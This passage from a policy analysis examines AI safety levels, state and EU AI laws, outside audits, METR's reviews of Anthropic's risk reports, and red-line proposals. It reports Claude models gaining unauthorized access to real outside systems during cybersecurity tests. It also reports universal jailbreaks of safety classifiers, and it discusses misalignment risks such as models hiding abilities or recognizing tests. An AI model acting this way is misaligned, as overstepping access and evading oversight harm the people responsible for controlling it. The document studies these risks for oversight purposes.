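A middle course is to agree on what the words mean and leave the thresholds open. SAE did something similar for cars. Its levels define who is driving, and engineers could use them without first agreeing on how safe an automated car had to be.

The most useful shared terms for AI might be ones that describe the state of the evidence, which a rating like "High" leaves out. Companies could agree on a few phrases, such as "ruled out", "not ruled out" and "confirmed", even while their tests are immature. The phrases would be most useful then, because so many models fall under "not ruled out".

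However, definitions are not completely neutral. A committee defining "novice" must decide whether a physics graduate counts, and that decision changes every threshold that uses the word. Companies may also decline to use an existing definition. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its "plain meaning", and deals separately with the specific definitions in laws such as California's SB 53. The term therefore has a different meaning in the policy than in the documents Anthropic writes to comply with the law.

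A modest shared vocabulary still seems achievable. In the summer of 2025, each company could have reported the name of its own threshold, the state of the evidence, and the safeguards in force. Anthropic would have written "CBRN-3, not ruled out, ASL-3 safeguards active" for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI would have written "High biological capability, not confirmed, High safeguards active" for ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind would have written "CBRN uplift 1, early warning reached" for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This would not have made the thresholds easier to compare, but a journalist could have seen at once that no company had confirmed that its model had the dangerous ability.

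## Have laws and regulators adopted the levels?

The rules on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union do not use the terms "ASL-3", "High" or "critical capability level", and Illinois's rules appear not to either. Legislators and officials decided which companies and disasters the rules would cover, then left each developer to set its own thresholds.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards in response. The law allows thresholds with several tiers but doesn't require them, so Anthropic could comply with numbered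 levels and a rival with a single unnamed limit.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

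The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used its own terms. It would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" to prevent "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, largely uses California's terms. The two states now mean much the same thing by "catastrophic risk", but outsiders can't assume that any two AI companies do.

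*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired. So Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, probably leaves the thresholds to developers too. Its best-known addition is a requirement for annual independent audits.

The European Union comes closest to requiring levels. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a "Safety and Security Framework" and define "systemic risk tiers" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers are based on what a model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model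 has not yet reached.

That last condition resembles Anthropic's abandoned promise to define each level in advance. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, thereby accepting a version of the rule it had dropped four months earlier. The European version is easier to meet because a company only has to describe the next tier of capability, whereas Anthropic had promised to work out a whole new level.

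The code's March 2025 draft also used an outside scale, calling for security that met RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text instead requires each company to state which attackers it means to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state.

| Rules | Do they name a company's levels? | Main terms | Who sets the thresholds for a model's abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Frontier AI framework, catastrophic risk, critical safety incident | Each developer; tiers are optional |
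| New York, RAISE Act | No | Largely California's since the amendments | Each developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently not | Similar to California's | Probably each developer |
| EU code, safety chapter | No | Safety and Security Framework, systemic risk tiers | Each signatory, usually as tiers |

Companies remain hard to compare under these rules. A Californian official may receive one framework with numbered levels and another with "High" and "Critical", and both can be lawful. How much the official learns will depend partly on how much detail California requires. Ziosi and co-authors list this among the design choices the state faces as it starts to implement the law.

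### One model, two documents

Anthropic released a separate document for these laws, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it.

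The compliance framework also grades models, using what Anthropic calls a "tiered system" to evaluate their capabilities. It covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The RSP covers fewer of these dangers, so a model could, for example, become much better at cyberattacks without any change in its "ASL-3 protections".

The two documents also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose testers found a serious risk that a model would help someone make a chemical weapon and kill 200 people with it. That is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it might not be one under the RSP, where Anthropic reserves the phrase for the most severe harms. Anthropic could honestly describe the model's catastrophic risk as very low in one document and a serious concern in the other. Anyone who reads a rating like "low, but still not negligible" in a system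 card needs to know which meaning applies.

There are good reasons to keep two documents. A company legally bound by every sentence of its policy would probably write a less ambitious one. Anthropic also says in version 3.0 of the RSP that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation.

But this puts Anthropic's best-known labels in the document with less legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, it removed the escalating levels from the RSP. It explained the change openly and at length, but SB 53 presumably wouldn't have required it to, because the RSP isn't the framework Anthropic uses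 to comply.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a false claim to have ASL-3 protections might well break the law. Such a claim would be harder to prove false now than in 2025, when ASL-3 was defined in more detail.

### How much the laws took from company frameworks

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its RSP, had "helped to inform" early AI policy, and gave California, New York and the European Union as examples. GovAI went further, writing that the companies' frameworks had "served as a foundation" for regulation in all three places. Both claims are about frameworks in general. The texts of the laws don't support the much bigger claim that named safety levels were the basis for them.

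Any law that used the levels would have needed review when Anthropic rewrote them in February 2026. California's law did not use them, so the state had nothing to amend. If legislators had required "ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent" in September 2025, the law would have relied on a standard that Anthropic rewrote within five months.

The idea of tying safeguards to thresholds has had more influence, especially in Europe. Signatories of the EU code define tiers, plan safeguards, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risk acceptable. This is close to the original if-then commitment, including the willingness to stop, which Anthropic has since made conditional on its competitors. California adopted less of the structure. SB 53 requires developers to explain their thresholds and safeguards but doesn't specify what must happen when a model crosses a threshold, so a company could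 comply by describing a lenient response and following it.

All of these governments adopted a duty for developers to write a framework. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* said the bill's requirements "aren't exactly groundbreaking", since most leading developers already did similar things. The duty to publish is weaker in Europe, where signatories give the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

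Anthropic shares even this influence with others. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, traces the bill to the vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required written safety protocols, and to the expert group that followed. Anthropic published its policy before both of these and before the Seoul commitments, so it very likely made a difference. But the order of events doesn't show how much of the influence was Anthropic's and how much came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Seoul summit and the Californian experts.

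Framework writers have also begun to take some terms from the laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code and only secondarily on what the companies' existing policies have in common.

Anthropic has borrowed from the laws too. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, though its own RSP doesn't use that definition. The framework's definition of a "critical safety incident" also closely follows California's. If AI policy is acquiring a common vocabulary, more of it seems to be coming from California law than from the safety levels.

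### The regulatory ladder

Anthropic planned to propose graded regulation to governments. In February 2026 it announced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was a set of policy proposals by July 1. Anthropic wrote that the right approach was a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that scale with risk. It thought the models of the time called for transparency and basic oversight, while more capable models would need more rigorous outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government involvement. For the most advanced models, it said the closest comparison might be the regulation of nuclear energy or finance.

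A ladder like this would grade the rules, whereas an ASL grades a company's safeguards. It could still have given legislators a shared set of steps if someone had specified which capabilities or risks would move the industry from one step to the next.

On July 8, Anthropic said that its *Advanced AI Framework*, published the month before, had fulfilled the goal. The framework's proposals don't include such steps. They would cover any company that develops models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. All of these developers would have the same main duties regarding biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

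The closest thing to a second threshold is the point at which a government agency could step in. Under one of Anthropic's options, it could do so if an assessment found that a company's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards working. The safety levels never measured this remaining risk.

The document keeps a little of the levels' graduated approach. Security would scale with the consequences of a theft, and penalties would rise with repeated violations. Anthropic suggests that governments could start with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models improve. It also thinks a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. But a legislator couldn't use the document to work out which rules should apply to a model twice as capable as today's.

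Anthropic promised "a set of ambitious policy proposals" and delivered them roughly on time, so it can fairly say it met the goal. It didn't build the ladder, and its current roadmap doesn't promise one. Anthropic has replaced the goal with two others: a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to companies, due on December 15, 2026, and one on the pace of AI development, due on January 15, 2027. For the second, it may instead publish its reasons for not making a proposal.

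### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no law comparable to SB 53. Its main agreement with AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

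The accord has four "layers", which could easily pass for levels in a headline, but they describe who does the checking.

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the rest.

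All four layers apply to any frontier model, however dangerous it is, so they don't indicate a model's abilities. The accord refers to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats without specifying how much capability in any of them should cause concern.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which gives them a chance to agree on common terms. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards. The companies could use them to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, although standards for internal controls can easily leave that out. The November proposal for government hazard levels would address it directly, but it has not been adopted.

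The administration has shown that it can change official vocabulary quickly when it wants to. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Trump asked Congress to write the change into law. The new term covers the whole field, so it doesn't help federal agencies distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one.

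### Amodei's principles for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of the whole industry. None of the five is a graded scale, and Amodei doesn't propose that Congress adopt the ASLs.

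The proposed power to block a model also doesn't rely on levels. According to Stanton's (2026) summary in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the government could stop a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public were "unacceptable". An agency would have to decide in each case whether a model's risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. That would help companies challenge a decision, but they couldn't predict one without knowing how much risk is unacceptable.

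The speed limit might make a scale necessary again. Amodei suggests it could be imposed through a waiting period during which developers couldn't use a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. Congress or an agency would then have to define "significantly greater", which means measuring how far one model is ahead of another. According to Stanton, Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research meant to make later models more capable, so nobody has to decide which level the model has reached.

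## Can anyone outside the company check that a level is met?

State laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds, so it matters whether anyone else can check what a developer says about its models. To confirm that a model "has ASL-3 protections", an outsider would have to look into at least three things:

- whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which outsiders can test by attacking them
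- whether the weights are hard to steal, which nobody can establish without access to the company's systems
- whether the model has crossed the threshold for these protections, or a higher one, which is a matter of judgment even for people with full access

### Attacking the safeguards

The best public evidence concerns jailbreaks. In February 2025, three months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic let the public attack a prototype of its classifiers for a week by trying to make a model answer eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. In an earlier private trial, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

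These results suggest that skilled people needed a lot of time to break the prototype, but don't show how well the finished system worked. Anthropic's bug bounty, which offered rewards for breaking the classifiers, is more relevant because it continued on Claude Opus 4 after the launch. Researchers apply for an invitation, and the company chooses the test questions.

Governments have tested the safeguards too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the American and British government institutes had attacked several versions of its classifiers and found a universal jailbreak. In response, the company restructured its safeguards instead of only patching that weakness. This is good evidence that outside testing improves the safeguards, but it also means a serious weakness had survived Anthropic's own testing.

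The ASL-3 Standard required Anthropic to fix jailbreaks quickly rather than prevent them all, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the company had failed to meet it. An outsider who breaks the classifiers can't see how soon the company would have noticed, or whether anyone else had used the same method.

The standard required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating "within the accepted risk range", which is close to a pass mark. In its activation report, the company says that its bug bounty and its monitoring of past conversations meet this requirement, but it gives no figures. If it had stated, for example, how many working universal jailbreaks it would tolerate in a year, outsiders could have compared their own results with that limit.

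Outside testers who attack the public product also can't find out where the safeguards are switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web. No bug bounty on the public version could have found this problem, though the missing filter isn't evidence that anyone misused the model.

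Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Until then, readers had relied on a rating that assumed more protection than the company had in place.

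### Inspecting the security

Outsiders can't lawfully test whether they could steal Claude's weights unless Anthropic invites them. But an auditor with access could easily check many of the individual controls. According to Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An auditor could try to reach the weights without approval, or inspect the records of past requests.

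Anthropic has had outside audits for several general security certificates, including ISO 27001, but these audits don't show that it could stop a criminal gang from stealing its model weights. The company also hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems.

The auditors who suggested improvements to the ASL-3 controls reviewed the controls' initial design, but a good design can fail in practice. The standard required Anthropic to plan audits of both the design and its implementation, so the company could meet this requirement before anyone had audited the implementation. No auditor appears to have published a finding on whether Anthropic meets the ASL-3 Security Standard.

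Better access would probably help outsiders check security more than the other two parts of the claim. An inspector could find out whether two people approved a request without settling how dangerous the model is. The 2025 standard also included a list of attackers that an inspector could test security against, but the current summary of ASL-3 protections doesn't include it.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

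More access is less help in judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had all its own test results for Claude Opus 4 and still couldn't say whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it would do much of what the threshold required without waiting to be sure that a model had crossed it.

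This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it leaves an outside checker with less to confirm. The checker can confirm that Anthropic wrote the report, but not that the company's judgment about the threshold was right.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks there is a more basic problem than access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on tests of good behavior because its training taught it to pass them.

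Cotra writes about the loss of control over AI, where the science is weakest. Her argument is weaker for security controls, and it could support a label like the 2023 version of ASL-3, which at least included some requirements an auditor could check, such as keeping logs for 30 days.

### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

The four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 were not equally visible, which makes them a useful test of self-assessment. Anyone with access to the dates could have noticed that an evaluation was three days late, but only someone who understood the tests was likely to notice that some of them left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. That omission mattered more because a poorly tested model looks less capable than it is and may get a lower level than it should.

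Anthropic had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report before it told the public, so it found the more important problem through its own process. But the company also decided what counted as a lapse, how serious each one was, and how to change the rules afterwards. In one case it argued that only an ambiguity in the policy made its conduct look like a breach. It may have been right about all of this, but outsiders had no way to tell whether its list of lapses was complete.

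Employees are often the first to know about a lapse. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy for reporting breaches of the RSP, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Preparing for an outside review sometimes leads a company to find a problem it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth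 incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have found it that summer without METR's request. None of this concerned ASL-3, but it shows that an honest internal search can miss incidents.

### METR's reviews

METR has carried out the most detailed published checks on Anthropic's Risk Reports. Its 2026 reviews tested the company's risk assessments, not whether any model met an ASL. They covered misaligned models and automated research but did not cover weapons.

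In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

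The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more elaborate. It builds its case from eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It lists some ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic thinks. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not really an outside check.

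METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

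Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion depends mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will need revisiting as the models improve.

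Anthropic redacted some examples from the public version of the Risk Report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

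METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR could say only that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Of METR's findings, this comes closest to a check on a level, because it concerns whether a model had reached a threshold the company had set.

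Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer in its August report, writing that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold of two.

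### What the redactions hid

On the same day, METR published a longer study of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

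Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That is hard to do because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

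Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold details that would let readers check how fast its research is moving. The same details could help a rival move faster, and a faster race could be dangerous. This reasoning will usually apply to the most informative evidence, so outsiders will probably receive conclusions more often than proof.

Anthropic could limit what the study covered as well as its text. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment for the study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that criticizing redactions might affect its future access.

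### Reviews, embedded evaluators and audits

METR's reviews are an early form of the external review that Anthropic included in version 3 of its policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the reviewers, so Anthropic has less freedom to pick a friendly one. The reviewer judges whether the company's argument about risk is sound, but doesn't certify a level or a procedure. A review of the weapons section would probably have to consider whether the ASL-3 protections work, because the argument depends on them, but the result would still be an opinion about the remaining risk.

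Embedded evaluators have a broader role. In September 2026, Amodei promised a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

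Reports of the arrangement emphasized different terms on what METR can publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasized that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasized that Anthropic could still require redactions. Both are right, and METR's November study shows how the two terms work together in practice. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

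Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

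Gyges wrote this before METR's autumn reviews, which included criticism of Anthropic despite METR's ties to the company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, whereas a bank can't tell its supervisor to drop part of an inspection.

Amodei said embedded evaluators would verify procedures, but they could also certify much of what "ASL-3" now means. To check Anthropic's promise that its classifiers won't become less robust, evaluators could run the same attacks against the old and new versions and publish which resisted them better. They could also check whether the classifiers were running everywhere they should be. Anthropic hasn't announced that anyone will do this.

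Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law appears to let developers set their own thresholds. If so, auditors will probably check whether a company followed its own published framework, and a company with a lenient framework could pass easily.

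Such an audit might not cover ASL-3, because Anthropic could keep its safety levels in the voluntary RSP, as it does in California. If it instead wrote the 2025 ASL-3 requirements, including the list of attackers, into the framework that Illinois auditors examine, someone outside the company would have to check them every year.

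## Is a single bright line clearer and easier to verify?

To understand Anthropic's safety levels, outsiders had to learn what each number graded, where the scale ended and which version of the policy was in force. They would have less to learn with a bright line, which is one stated limit with a fixed consequence and no steps on either side. An example is a ban on releasing any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. When a bright line marks something forbidden, people often call it a red line.

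### What the advocates want

On September 22, 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the best-known appeal for AI red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, 200 prominent politicians and scientists initially signed it. The campaign's website later listed more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations.

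The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, explained that if nations can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI, "they must at least ..." (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). In a press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

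Scientists had made a similar appeal in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarizes their statement as encouraging national regulation and international collaboration to enforce red lines. The scientists proposed specific lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

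The Global Call is less specific. It suggests several possible lines, such as bans on bioweapon design, mass surveillance and AI impersonation, but leaves the choice to governments. This probably made it easier for so many people to sign, but it also means they agreed to have lines without agreeing where to put them, much as companies had agreed in Seoul to have thresholds. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* argues that a credible treaty would need clear prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body. In early December 2026, there was little sign that governments would agree on even the prohibitions by the deadline.

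### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice, between "rules" and "standards". A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers set a speed limit before anyone drives, while a court decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was unreasonable. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but drivers can follow it and the police can enforce it more easily. The extra work is worthwhile when similar cases come up often.

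This argument gives reasons both for and against a fixed rule for AI. Companies release only a few of the most advanced models each year, and each differs from the last, so lawmakers would have to put a lot of work into a rule that might fit only a handful of cases. But if a court decides whether the risk was reasonable only after a catastrophe, it is too late to prevent the harm. Someone has to judge the model beforehand, and a rule at least lets the developer know what the judgment will be.

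Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example of a pure standard in November 2026. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company could tell in advance what would change his mind. It would be much easier to hold him to a promise to stop at a stated limit, but the company might then stop too early or too late.

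A single line is also easier to remember than a series of safety levels, and harder to loosen without anyone noticing. If 30 governments had agreed on one limit, all of them would have to agree to move it, and anyone who remembered the original would see the change. But this protection comes mainly from the number of governments, since a company can reword its own red line as easily as its own safety levels.

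A few words can change what a threshold covers. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced "significantly help" in its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons with a requirement that the model substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give significant help to the attackers in question but did not meet the new threshold. The models might not have met the old threshold either, since it covered only far more destructive weapons. Anthropic could have edited a bright line in the old words just as easily.

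### Lines on conduct, computing power and capability

Whether outsiders can see that someone has crossed a line depends on what the line limits.

| What the line limits | Example | What an observer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No AI system may pose as a human being | A witness or a record of the act | The act may be secret, or come to light only after the harm |
| Computing power | No training run above 10²⁶ operations without a license | The number of chips, their speed and how long they ran | The same computing power can produce a more capable model as methods improve |
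| Capability | No model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | Tests, and a judgment about what the results mean | The tests may not settle the question |

A bright line on conduct is often the easiest to understand. If a company promises not to release a model to the public and then releases it anyway, everyone can see it the same day. Conduct inside a government or a company is harder to observe. A state can conceal mass surveillance, and people may not find out that an AI system has copied itself onto other computers until it has spread.

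Some proposals sound like limits on conduct but are limits on capability. The scientists' line on weapons of mass destruction, for example, limits what a model could help people do, whereas a ban on using AI to design a biological weapon limits what people do with it. The scientists' phrase "substantially increase" is also as open to argument as Anthropic's "significantly help".

Computing power is easier to measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector could check the arithmetic. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, together they perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

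A clear compute threshold can still misclassify models because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as Anthropic acknowledged when it proposed its own line at 10²⁵ operations. If a developer made its training methods ten times as efficient, it could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The new model would be just as capable, but it would fall outside California's definition of a "frontier model".

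OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November. During pretraining, before a language model learns to act as an assistant, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of a text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/4, its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to 1/3, the loss falls to about 1.10.

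Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

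Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while making its model much more capable in that stage. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable. And because Pachocki proposed a series of limits, each with its own milestone, his plan is closer to a ladder with measurable steps than to a single line.

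### The zone of ambiguity

A line based on capability would track the danger most closely, but a model can fall in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic could handle this uncertainty internally by adding safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own doubts made "a weak external case" for asking rivals and governments to act.

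Having a single line would not make it easier to verify which side of it a model is on. Suppose a model's ability to assist with weapons lies on a scale from 0 to 100, the danger starts at 60, and tests can be wrong by 15 points in either direction. Any model that scores between 45 and 75 could be on either side of the line. If the policy also had lines at 30 and 90, removing them would not narrow that range.

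A single line would reduce the number of arguments, since nearly every score is within 15 points of one of the three lines, but each argument would matter more. With several levels, a company that isn't sure which one applies can adopt the next level's safeguards early, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, a burden it considered reasonable. If the only consequence of crossing the line had been a ban on release, the same precaution in May 2025 would have meant withholding Claude Opus 4 on evidence that Anthropic found inconclusive. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude from the tests that its model is below the line, and a regulator that imposed the ban could expect a lawsuit.

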